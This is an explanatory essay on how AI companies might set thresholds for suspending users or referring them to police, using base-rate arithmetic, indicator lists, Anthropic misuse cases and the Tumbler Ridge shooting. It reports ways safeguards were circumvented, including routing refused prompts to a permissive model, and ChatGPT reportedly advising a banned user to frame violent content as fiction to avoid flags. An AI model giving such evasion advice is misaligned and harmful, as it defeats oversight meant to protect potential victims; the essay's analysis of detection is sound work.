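In this invented example, an AI company has 100 million users, 10 of whom are each planning an attack that would do $100 million of harm. The company uses a classifier, software that sorts conversations into suspicious and harmless ones. It flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else, which produces about 100,000 flagged users, 9 of them planners. The probability that a flagged user is planning an attack is therefore 0.009%.

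Staff then review every flag. They escalate 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 1,008 users, of whom about 8, or 0.8%, are real cases.

The company can suspend these users or refer them to the police. Suspension costs $500 per user and averts only 5% of the expected harm, because most planners could switch to another company's model. Referral costs $30,000 and averts 30%. The last row of the table assumes a higher cost for referral.

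| Action | Cost per user | Share of loss averted | Threshold | On the flag alone (0.009%) | After review (0.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | $500 | 5% | 0.01% | Not met | Met |
| Police referral | $30,000 | 30% | 0.1% | Not met | Met |
| Police referral at a higher price | $300,000 | 30% | 1% | Not met | Not met |

Suspending everyone the classifier flagged, based on the flag alone, would cost about $50 million, slightly more than the roughly $45 million of harm it would avert. After review, suspension and referral would each avert more harm than they cost at the original prices. Referring 1,008 people would cost about $30 million and avert about $243 million of expected harm.

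A company that waited until a threat was more likely than not would refer nobody, because 0.8% is far below 50%. With these figures, a 50% threshold would make sense only if each referral cost $15 million, and few people who ask for that level of proof would put the cost so high.

The review stage is also a protective action. The company could not justify suspension or referral without it. Referral at $30,000 after review yields a net benefit of about $213 million, so the company could spend up to about $2,100 reviewing each flag without a net loss.

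The thresholds in the table compare each action with doing nothing. If the company is going to suspend the account anyway, it should base the threshold for a referral on how much more loss the referral would avert. Suppose that suspension alone averts 5% of the loss, and suspension and referral together avert 30%. The referral then adds 25 percentage points at a cost of $30,000, and its threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.12%.

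### How strong the evidence has to be

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it appears when a threat is real than when it is not. The classifier in the example flags 90% of planners and 0.1% of other users, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 900. Passing review has a ratio of 90. The two ratios multiply to 81,000, which is very strong evidence by most standards. But the initial odds that any given user was a planner were one to ten million, so this evidence raises the probability to only about 0.8%.

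Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how strong evidence must be for a flag to be right at least half the time. If 1% of people pose the threat, the likelihood ratio must be at least 99. In the example, it would have to be about ten million. Pollanen studies software that US courts use to predict which defendants will commit a violent crime before trial. At a base rate of 3%, such a tool would need a ratio of about 32, but published evidence suggests that current tools reach between 2 and 6. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the same people remain above and below the cut-off.

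Pollanen applies the 50% standard to detention, which takes away a person's liberty, and compares it with the civil law's "more likely than not". For cheaper actions the evidence can be much weaker, and signal detection theory gives the exact amount. The theory dates from the 1950s and describes how an observer should decide whether a faint signal is present. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows that the observer should answer "yes" when the likelihood ratio is at least

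(odds against a signal) × (net cost of a false alarm ÷ net gain from a correct "yes").

This is the cost-loss rule in another form. For a $30,000 referral, the odds against are ten million to one. A false alarm costs $30,000 and a correct referral gains about $30 million, so the second factor, the ratio of cost to gain, is about one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives a required likelihood ratio of about 10,000. The evidence in the example has a likelihood ratio eight times that.

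Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face the same conflict. The rarity of bombs is a reason to demand strong evidence before acting, but the harm from missing one is a reason to act on weak evidence. Landy cites research suggesting that people are bad at finding the right balance when the signal is very rare. This is a good reason to calculate the threshold beforehand rather than leave it to whoever is on duty.

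The rarity of misuse also makes a detector's test scores misleading. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies a hypothetical lie detector test to two groups of 10,000 people, assuming that the test is more accurate than real polygraphs are in the field. Depending on the cut-off, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty in a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, compared with between 0.5% and 5% in a group of security employees that included 10 spies.

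*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but when 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of alerts would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that published tests tend to hide this problem because they contain a much larger share of misuse than real traffic does. A good score on one is therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in use.

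Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders in computer networks. Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people still did not seem to understand clearly how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

The invented example may be too optimistic about the review stage for a similar reason. The harmless conversations that reach reviewers are those the classifier wrongly flagged, and these are probably harder to recognise as harmless. With attacks at 2% of runs, 11.7% of the hijacked-agent detector's alerts were correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were correct when all the harmless runs resembled attacks. If the company's reviewers wrongly forwarded 10% of harmless cases instead of 1%, the probability after review would drop to about 0.08%, and even a $30,000 referral would no longer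 be justified.

### What a wrongful referral costs

The table's last row sets the cost of a referral at $300,000, which makes the threshold 1%. The probability after review is still 0.8%, so the company should refer nobody. The recommendation changes when a referral costs about $240,000, even though the users, the classifier and the reviewers stay the same.

Almost all of the people referred would be innocent, so the cost of a referral mostly reflects the harm to an innocent person. Police officers might arrive at someone's home with guns drawn, or an employer might hear about the investigation. Other users might stop asking an AI model about poisons or depression. People disagree about how to weigh these harms against a small reduction in the risk of a murder, and more data on the classifier wouldn't settle that disagreement. The value of L is just as open to dispute. If the harm from an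 attack were $200 million instead of $100 million, the threshold for the expensive referral would be 0.5%, and referring all 1,008 people would again be the right choice.

The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about screening for spies. Scientific analysis can clarify the trade-offs, but the choice depends on value judgements, which the Council thought elected officials or people they designate were best placed to make. An unelected AI company makes this kind of choice for its users and the public when it sets its own threshold for calling the police.

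*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) sets a threshold for warning that a bridge may fail by weighing the cost of unnecessary closures against the cost of a collapse. It describes the threshold as conditional on its assumed costs, which vary by region. An AI company could likewise publish its assumed costs alongside its trigger threshold, so that critics could identify which number they disagree with.

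Percentages as small as 0.8% are hard to picture. Pollanen suggests stating how many people the authorities must detain to prevent one violent offence. In the invented example, the company would refer about 124 people for each real planner, and about 415 for each attack averted, because referral averts only 30% of the harm. Readers will disagree about whether preventing $100 million of harm justifies 415 police investigations, but these counts let them see the tradeoff.

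The average harm from a false alarm also doesn't show which groups are harmed most. Pollanen shows that when police watch one group more closely, its innocent members accumulate more recorded "risk factors". A tool that counts these factors will be wrong more often about that group, even if its members offend no more than anyone else. Something similar could happen to biologists, or to users in countries a company already regards with suspicion.

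### When nobody knows the probability

No company knows how many of its users are planning an attack. The example assumed 10, but the true number could be 1 or 100. The National Research Council had the same problem estimating the number of spies. It suggested starting from the 139 known American cases between 1940 and 1994, adding an estimate of the cases that the authorities had kept secret, and using a plausible range instead of a single figure.

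*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends the same for tools that protect people from fraudulent calls and messages. In one of its cases, 1% of interactions are attacks. A defence stops 900 of 1,000 attacks but also interrupts 990 honest interactions, so 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If only 0.1% of interactions were attacks, about 8% of interventions would be correct. Whether 8% is good enough depends on the intervention. A callback before a large bank transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. Checking only large transfers may also help, because attacks are likely to make up a greater share of them.

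A break-even value is often easier to find than a probability. The designer works out how common the threat would have to be for the action to pay for itself, and then asks whether it could plausibly be that common. After review in the invented example, the break-even points are:

- for suspension, one planner among about 800 million users;
- for a $30,000 referral, a little over one planner among 100 million users;
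- for a $300,000 referral, between 12 and 13 planners among 100 million users.

Suppose the company's experts disagree, and their estimates range from 2 planners to 50. Every estimate in that range supports suspending accounts, and also supports making referrals at the lower price, so the experts don't need to agree before the company does either. For referrals at the higher price, the break-even point falls within the range. A better estimate could therefore change the decision, which gives the company a reason to pay for one.

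The same method works for the other inputs. If nobody knows what share of the harm a suspension prevents, the company can calculate the smallest share that would justify it. At a probability of 0.8% and a cost of $500, that share is about 0.06%, so anyone who objects to the cost would have to believe that suspension prevents almost none of the harm.

### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

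The choice so far has been between acting now and never acting, but it is usually also possible to wait and learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this option in their 1974 article *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of developing wild land. Development permanently destroys the wilderness, so a developer who waits keeps both options. If better information may arrive, the ability to use it has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value. The threshold for an irreversible step should therefore be higher than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest.

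In another example with invented figures, a company wants to publish a model's weights, which it can't take back afterward. Publication would bring $50 million of benefits, with a 2% chance of enabling an attack that does $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $40 million, so publishing now has an expected net benefit of $10 million. But a three-month test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would cost $5 million. If the company waits, it has a 98% chance of safely gaining the $50 million, so its expected net benefit is $44 million after the cost of the delay. Waiting is therefore worth $34 million more than publishing now, even though publishing now is better than never publishing.

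If the company offered the model only through its own servers, it could withdraw the model when the test results came in. Waiting would then be worth much less, as long as an attack was unlikely in the first three months.

Arrow and Fisher's argument can support either action or delay, depending on which is harder to reverse. The FBI supervisor who suggested watching Moussaoui was right that more information could be valuable, but the Minneapolis agent who objected was worried about an attack, which no later information could undo. Waiting is worthwhile if new evidence could change the decision, if it will arrive in time, and if little can go wrong before then. A temporary suspension can sometimes help by limiting what a user can do while staff keep investigating, although the user will then know that someone has noticed.

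*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models this choice and applies it to Pearl Harbor. A US Navy analyst starts on 27 November 1941, and the Japanese aircraft carriers stay radio silent for the next ten days. Every half day she updates the probability that they are heading for each of six targets, then decides whether to raise an alert or wait for the next signal. An alert about Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, needs two days of lead time to be useful, and in the model, raising it earlier adds no benefit.

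With the inputs Blum and Paté-Cornell chose, the best date for an Oahu alert was 2 December, five days before the real attack. The probability of an attack there was still too small to see on their chart, and Manila Bay was a far more likely target. The alert was worth giving because they assumed that an unexpected attack would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert. They admit that no documents support this ratio and that it rests on their own sense of history, so their result isn't evidence that the Navy should have known. It does show how an alert can be justified at a probability that most officials would ignore, if the alert is much less harmful than an unexpected attack.

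### The precautionary principle

Some people think calculations like these are the wrong approach when the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions of the principle require precautions whenever an activity might cause serious harm, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

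The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent. Precautions and inaction also carry risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids them too. For example, an AI company could delay a vaccine by suspending every user who asks about viruses, but it could also help a murderer by suspending nobody. According to Sunstein, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, such as the harm done when regulators are slow to approve medicines. He accepted the weak version but considered it close to a truism.

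Defenders of the principle have narrowed it in response. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limited it to realistic threats where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond a safe minimum, and face alternatives that could turn out intolerably badly. In those cases he would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), added a consistency test, which a precaution fails if the same version of the principle would also rule it out. This answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence, because a measure whose side effects are as frightening as the original threat would fail the test. Sunstein also proposed a principle for catastrophic risks that took account of costs, so the two sides are closer than the debate suggests.

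The weak version, a rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, is also more useful than Sunstein allowed. It would have been directly relevant when FBI headquarters demanded more proof about Moussaoui than the law required. But it doesn't determine how much to spend on a precaution, so a designer still needs the cost-loss rule or something like it.

The cost-loss rule has its own difficulty with catastrophes, because the threshold shrinks towards zero as L grows. Suppose each planner in the invented example could start a pandemic that did $1 trillion of harm. The threshold for a $30,000 referral would fall to one in ten million, which equals the share of planners among all users. The company would then break even by reporting all 100 million of its users to the police without reading any of their messages.

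This result is absurd because C and e change as the number of referrals grows. Police who received 100 million names could investigate hardly any of them, so each referral would avert almost nothing. They might also stop taking the company's reports seriously. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* examines this effect for weather warnings. A designer can avoid the problem by limiting the number of cases as well as setting a probability threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a 2024 experiment on monitoring AI agents in which only 2% of runs could go to expensive human review. With such a limit, staff take the most suspicious cases first and stop when they run out of capacity, even if the next case is above the threshold.

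## Choosing indicators of misuse and combining weak ones

An action threshold is of little use until staff know what evidence to look for. American intelligence agencies took on a similar problem around 1948, when they began listing what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war.

### How intelligence agencies write indicator lists

The analyst starts from the attack and works backwards. An army that is about to attack must supply its troops, move them or at least put them on alert, and issue an order, so all of these steps go on the list. The analyst then makes each entry as specific as possible. "Mobilisation" gives an observer very little to look for, so a list may break it down into a dozen separate actions. The details come from the enemy's military doctrine and its actions in earlier crises. Crises that ended in war are the most useful, because when a crisis fades away nobody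 can be sure which moves were real preparations.

The most valuable indicators are steps that an attacker can neither skip nor hide. Even before a major war, an enemy takes only a fraction of the steps on a long list of indicators, and outsiders see only a fraction of those. In 1962, the West saw no sign from inside the Soviet Union that it was preparing to send thousands of troops and their missiles to Cuba. American intelligence noticed the force only because it had to travel by sea.

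Agencies used to divide their lists of indicators into early and late signs, but most stopped because the signs didn't reliably appear in that order. For example, some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months.

Analysts keep a chronology of every unusual event as well as a checklist, because a checklist alone has never been enough to produce a warning. They date each event by when it happened, not when someone reported it, which may show that seemingly unrelated events started in the same week. An AI company could keep a similar record for a group of linked accounts, to spot unusual sequences of conversations that each look ordinary.

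### Which signs are worth keeping

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials, somewhere to work and a way to release the result, and AI mainly helps with the knowledge. A 2025 RAND report, summarised in The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, found that a working weapon would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. Forecasts for other kinds of attack are similar. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Jen Easterly, who led CISA during "Shields Up", predicted that an AI-enabled cyberattack would probably be a quiet evolution of familiar tactics. If these forecasts are right, the list of indicators should include much of what police and network defenders already look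 for.

An indicator is useful if someone can observe it and if it is much rarer among innocent people than among attackers. Many indicators fail the second test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria that has used commercial AI models since 2023. Among other things, its fighters wanted to master jumping motorcycles over defensive trenches. An AI company can easily observe a question about motorcycle jumps, but nearly everyone who asks one has an innocent interest in motorcycling. The question is informative only when combined with other evidence, such as a link between the account and a known militant.

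Companies can also find indicators by studying accounts they have already banned. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones, but that "orchestration", the ability to organise AI agents to carry out the stages of an attack, now does. The company had documented this method in November 2025 in a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign, and later saw lone criminals use it. It has since extended its automated detection to cover high-risk behaviour identified in the study.

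Orchestration, or running several AI agents at once, is useful for ranking accounts already under suspicion. It is less useful for identifying suspicious accounts, because ordinary programmers do it too. A collection of banned accounts can't show how common a sign is among innocent users. It also leaves out misusers careful enough to avoid a ban, who may behave differently.

### What an AI company sees and what others see

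No single organisation can observe every step of an attack. The table lists example signs of misuse, who might notice them and why an innocent person might show them.

| Step | Possible sign | Who might see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Many questions about a dangerous subject | AI company | Study, fiction or defensive research |
| Hiding | Several accounts with shared payment details or connections | AI company | An office, or a user in a blocked country |
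| Obtaining materials | Unusual purchases or travel | Sellers, banks, border officials | Ordinary research or trade |
| Breaking into a network | Logins from unfamiliar places | The victim, security firms | Staff who are travelling |
| Releasing a pathogen | A cluster of unusual illness | Doctors, health authorities | A natural outbreak |

An AI company can see plans long before anyone else, and sometimes it sees what a user is trying to hide. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher working on toxins for a national programme used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and asked it to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague. Anthropic saw that request, but someone who later obtained the reports would not have.

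Links between accounts can matter as much as the requests. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a small Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who saw just one of those would have found nothing wrong. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of any role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed that the users believed they were talking to a human. The pattern was visible only across the accounts and in the studio's software.

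Purchases and laboratory work usually come later, but they can be stronger evidence because fewer innocent people do them. The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) argues that a chemical or biological attack is so complicated that security services should notice the planning. It suggests that AI could help by flagging unusual travel and purchases of precursor materials, the ingredients of a weapon. This is more convincing for a small terrorist group than for a state laboratory, which routinely buys such materials. A cyberattack may not require any unusual purchases.

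By the time doctors notice an illness, it is too late to prevent the attack, although there may still be time to limit it. The cause may also be unclear. Anthropic noted, for example, that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak, because the virus already circulates in nature.

### Combining weak signs

Several weak signs can together justify an action that none of them would justify alone. In this invented example, one user in ten million is planning an attack, as in the earlier cost calculations. An account shows three indications with likelihood ratios of 50, 20 and 30. If the indications are independent, the ratios multiply, and the odds become

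(1 / 10,000,000) × 50 × 20 × 30 = 0.003,

which is a probability of about 0.3%. At the costs assumed earlier, this is above the thresholds for suspending the account (0.01%) and for a $30,000 police referral (0.1%).

The signs are independent if innocent users who show one are no more likely than other innocent users to show another, and the same is true among planners. Real users often break this condition. For example, a novelist plotting a thriller about a poisoning may ask how a poison works, how the police would investigate the death and when a railway station is busiest, all for the same book.

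The likelihood ratios in the example could come from percentages like these:

| Question about | Planners who ask | Other users who ask | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poison | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Police methods | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Crowds | 30% | 1% | 30 |

If the signs were independent, about 200 innocent people out of 100 million users would ask all three questions. Suppose instead that 60,000 of the users are writing thrillers and each asks all three. The percentages in the table can stay the same, because 60,000 people are only 0.06% of all users. But the number of innocent people who ask all three questions rises from about 200 to about 60,000. The joint likelihood ratio is then nearer 100 than 30,000, and the probability that the account belongs to a planner is about 0.001%, which is too low even for a suspension. The company would have overstated its evidence by a factor of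 300 if it had multiplied the three ratios.

Overlap among planners, by contrast, strengthens the evidence. If every planner who asks about crowds also asks the other two questions, 30% of planners ask all three instead of 6%, and the evidence is five times stronger.

A company with 100 million users can measure how often innocent users show a whole combination of signs by counting how often it appears in ordinary traffic. It can't measure this for people planning misuse, because it has hardly any confirmed cases. Until it has a count for innocent users, it is safer to treat signs that could share one innocent cause as a single sign. Reviewers can look for such a cause by asking what innocent explanation would account for everything in the file.

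They can also look for evidence that would be unlikely if the user had an ordinary purpose. If planners are 1,000 times as likely as thriller writers to buy restricted laboratory supplies, learning of such a purchase would raise the probability that the user is a planner from 0.001% to about 1%. A supplier would know about the purchase, but the AI company probably wouldn't.

The absence of a sign is usually weak evidence of innocence. Half of the planners in the example never ask about poisons, so not having asked only cuts the odds that a user is a planner roughly in half.

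### Anthropic's biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of biological research that worried the company. In the chikungunya case, the company investigated because of two indications together: the proposed changes would help the virus spread and evade immunity, and the work would take place at a military institute.

The investigation led to the covert platform and the bans, and more evidence came in after the operator returned. With Claude's help, the platform's developer had written a test that failed whenever the platform sent Claude a prompt it would reject instead of sending that prompt to a more permissive model. The developer told Claude the work was meant to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit research papers from the chikungunya project. The papers described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic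 inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. This made it more likely that the research was real, but a vaccine project would also have produced papers.

The bird flu researcher, whom Anthropic discovered in the same month, was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and how it causes severe disease outside the lungs. Such work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also show someone how to make one or lead to a laboratory accident. Judging by labels in the data, the research group probably had physical samples of the virus. The researcher had credible institutional links, but connected through a server in the United States and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username.

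The connection, the email service and the username are all signs of concealment, but they could share one innocent cause. The researcher was in a country where Anthropic offers no service, so anyone there who wanted help with statistics would also have had to hide their location. Multiplying the weights of the three signs as if they were independent would repeat the mistake in the novelist example. Anthropic fairly treated the concealment as evidence that researchers knew they needed a covert identity, but someone who just wanted to use a good AI model could have known that too.

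The bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because filters on its stronger models blocked the most dangerous subjects. The company estimated that the two models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The filters did much less in the other three cases. Opus 5, a far more capable model, drafted a whole grant application in about an hour for a customer of the orthopoxvirus reseller. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two other researchers were working on venoms and toxins that could become either painkillers or weapons. The filters were designed to keep novices away from known biological weapons with catastrophic potential and were never meant to catch such work.

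Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. Neither this ban nor the arrest of Moussaoui for overstaying his permitted time in the country required proof of a harmful purpose. A clear rule that is easy to check can let a company act without knowing whether a user intends harm. But such a rule applies equally to harmless users who break it, and there seem to be many of them. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

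The company did not take its cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. It concluded that a filter can't reliably identify intent in technical work with both good and harmful uses. Safe access would also require checks on accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to investigate misuse. This evidence would not have led to action under a strict standard requiring a credible and imminent threat, but it was a good reason to examine who was using the models and how.

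### Users and models that no provider watches

Indicators based on requests work only if someone is watching the model. A user who splits a project between several companies leaves each with only part of the evidence. If the user in the invented example sent each of the three questions to a different company, the most worried company would estimate a probability of 0.0005%, far below its threshold for a suspension. The dating-app studio split its work this way for practical reasons, using Claude for the conversations, a small model from another developer to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures.

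Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there may be no provider able to monitor its use. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, turns up about 15,000 versions altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. Removing the safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars. He estimated that open-weight models stay about six months behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. If so, a dangerous ability that a company can monitor today may be available without monitoring six months later.

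A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and then explain how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine predictions. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The exercise partly makes up for the lack of precedents. Cold War analysts could refine their lists of indicators after each real invasion, but people writing such lists for AI misuse have to imagine the first major attack.

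Casper and his co-authors predict that the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This is a reason to include indicators that don't depend on a model's provider, such as purchases and network intrusions. They call their predictions falsifiable, but this one could be hard to test, because almost any closed model that contributed to a major attack would look poorly safeguarded afterward. Closed models from the largest companies are not reliably safe either. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an early test of open and closed models by Tech Against Terrorism that also gave poor results.

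For closed models, Casper was confident that good monitors would miss very few harmful actions. He also recommended monitoring users and "shadow banning" (quietly restricting) those who ask more than one or two questions about biological hazards. Anthropic's toxin cases count against his claim about monitors, because its staff could read the requests in full and still not tell whether the work was harmful. Shadow banning at that threshold would affect a great many students. A hidden restriction does less damage than a police visit, but a student who doesn't know about it can't appeal.

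### Attackers who learn the list

A sign loses value once attackers know that someone is looking for it. If half of the planners who would have asked about poisons learn to avoid the question, its likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 25. Some attackers already take steps to avoid detection. Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The dating-app studio built a component that was active only while an app store was reviewing its apps.

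Designers can respond by choosing indicators that are hard to avoid, such as seeking access to a laboratory when the work requires one, over the wording of a question, which a user can change in seconds. A company can also publish the general categories it monitors while keeping the exact combinations and cut-offs secret. Outsiders are then less able to check whether the rules are fair, so an independent auditor would need to see the full list.

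Reviewers can also check a random sample of accounts that no indicator has flagged, mainly to measure how common each sign is among ordinary people. This will rarely catch an attacker. If one user in ten million is planning an attack, a random sample of 1,000 accounts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one.

### Pooling weak signals

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Easterly, who worked in counterterrorism before leading CISA, compared recent incidents involving AI agents with the warnings of summer 2001. She argued that institutions often had the signs of a coming disaster but couldn't combine them into a case that persuaded anyone to act. She proposed a way to bring such scattered evidence together.

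Under her proposal, the US government would convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the largest AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of open-weight and Chinese models. They would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals was, and what to do now if it was true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment listing the evidence for and against each scenario, what the council didn't know, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to a single White House official who could order more tests of a model, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

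The official's role is the most important part of the plan. The FBI had most of the information in the Moussaoui case, but nobody had the job of putting it together and deciding what to do. Easterly said an earlier CISA partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, had shown that competing companies would share sensitive threat information. But she said it had no regular schedule and no power to make anything happen. She believes the council would not need a new agency or a new law.

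A body that looks for the most dangerous explanation will usually find one. Listing the evidence against each explanation would help, and the council could also ask for the most likely harmless one. It would also have to watch for double counting. Two companies that report the same group of attackers may appear to have found two groups, just as the novelist's questions appear to be separate signs. Listing events by the date they happened would make some of these duplicates easier to spot.

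The council would also deal with incidents and capabilities rather than individual users, so it probably wouldn't connect three questions that one person had asked three companies. Connecting them would require the companies to compare the conversations of people they only slightly suspect, nearly all of whom would be innocent. Anthropic already shares findings with other AI companies, but it does so after an investigation has given it stronger grounds for concern.

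## When an AI company should report a user to the police

A mistaken police referral does more harm than a mistaken ban. One case has dominated the debate about when a company should refer a user to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over messages about gun violence but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

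### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the company's usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned her for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not referred her to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

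Staff had discussed calling the Canadian police, but the company decided against it. In later lawsuits, victims' families claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended reporting it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province of British Columbia alleges company leaders rejected the review team's advice. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, reviewers and leaders applied the same rule to the same messages and reached opposite conclusions, so the rule left a lot to individual judgement.

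Van Rootselaar was 18 when she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account. Its system for catching banned users who came back had missed her.

OpenAI has not released the chats. Most of what the public knows about them comes from Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones, who reviewed large parts of both accounts. He described long fantasies about mass killings, discussions of firearms and explosives, and talk of becoming notorious (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban through the second account. ChatGPT explained why the system had flagged her and reportedly suggested presenting violent content as fiction or a hypothetical,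 so that it would "never get flagged again". ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she got around this by repeating or slightly rewording them.

Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about when shootings happen during school hours. They are the closest thing to a specific warning in the published accounts, but they came far too late for a careful review. The evidence in June 2025 was probably vaguer, but the police would have had more than seven months to act on it.

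OpenAI's lawyers describe the chats differently. They told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. These figures seem to describe her second account, because OpenAI had banned the first in June. If so, she may have been using the second account before the ban, and a search for accounts opened after the ban would have missed it.

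### The old rule and the new one

In 2025, OpenAI's published rule allowed reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. In a letter sent on 26 February 2026, O'Leary announced that the company had since made its criteria "more flexible". OpenAI may now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

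This is a substantial change, because OpenAI no longer requires a specific warning before it calls the police. Her letter described the old test as looking for "planning" and the new one as judging "risk". A person can be dangerous without having chosen a target or a date, which a plan usually includes.

The rule still requires the risk to be "imminent and credible", and OpenAI repeated both words when it published its criteria in April 2026. The attack was more than seven months away when reviewers read the messages, so if the account would qualify today, "imminent" can't simply mean "soon". OpenAI may now assume that a danger could be close when nobody knows the timing. That would be sensible, but a reviewer who reads "imminent" literally would still reject the case. FBI headquarters made a similar mistake with Moussaoui in 2001, when staff applied a stricter test than the law required.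 OpenAI could prevent such mistakes by telling reviewers what to do when the timing is unknown.

OpenAI has not said publicly exactly when it changed the rule. O'Leary wrote only that the company had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", and OpenAI did not give a date when reporters asked, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because Van Rootselaar used the second account until February 2026, so a rule that took effect in the autumn of 2025 would have covered her while she was still using ChatGPT. When Follman asked whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, the company declined to answer.

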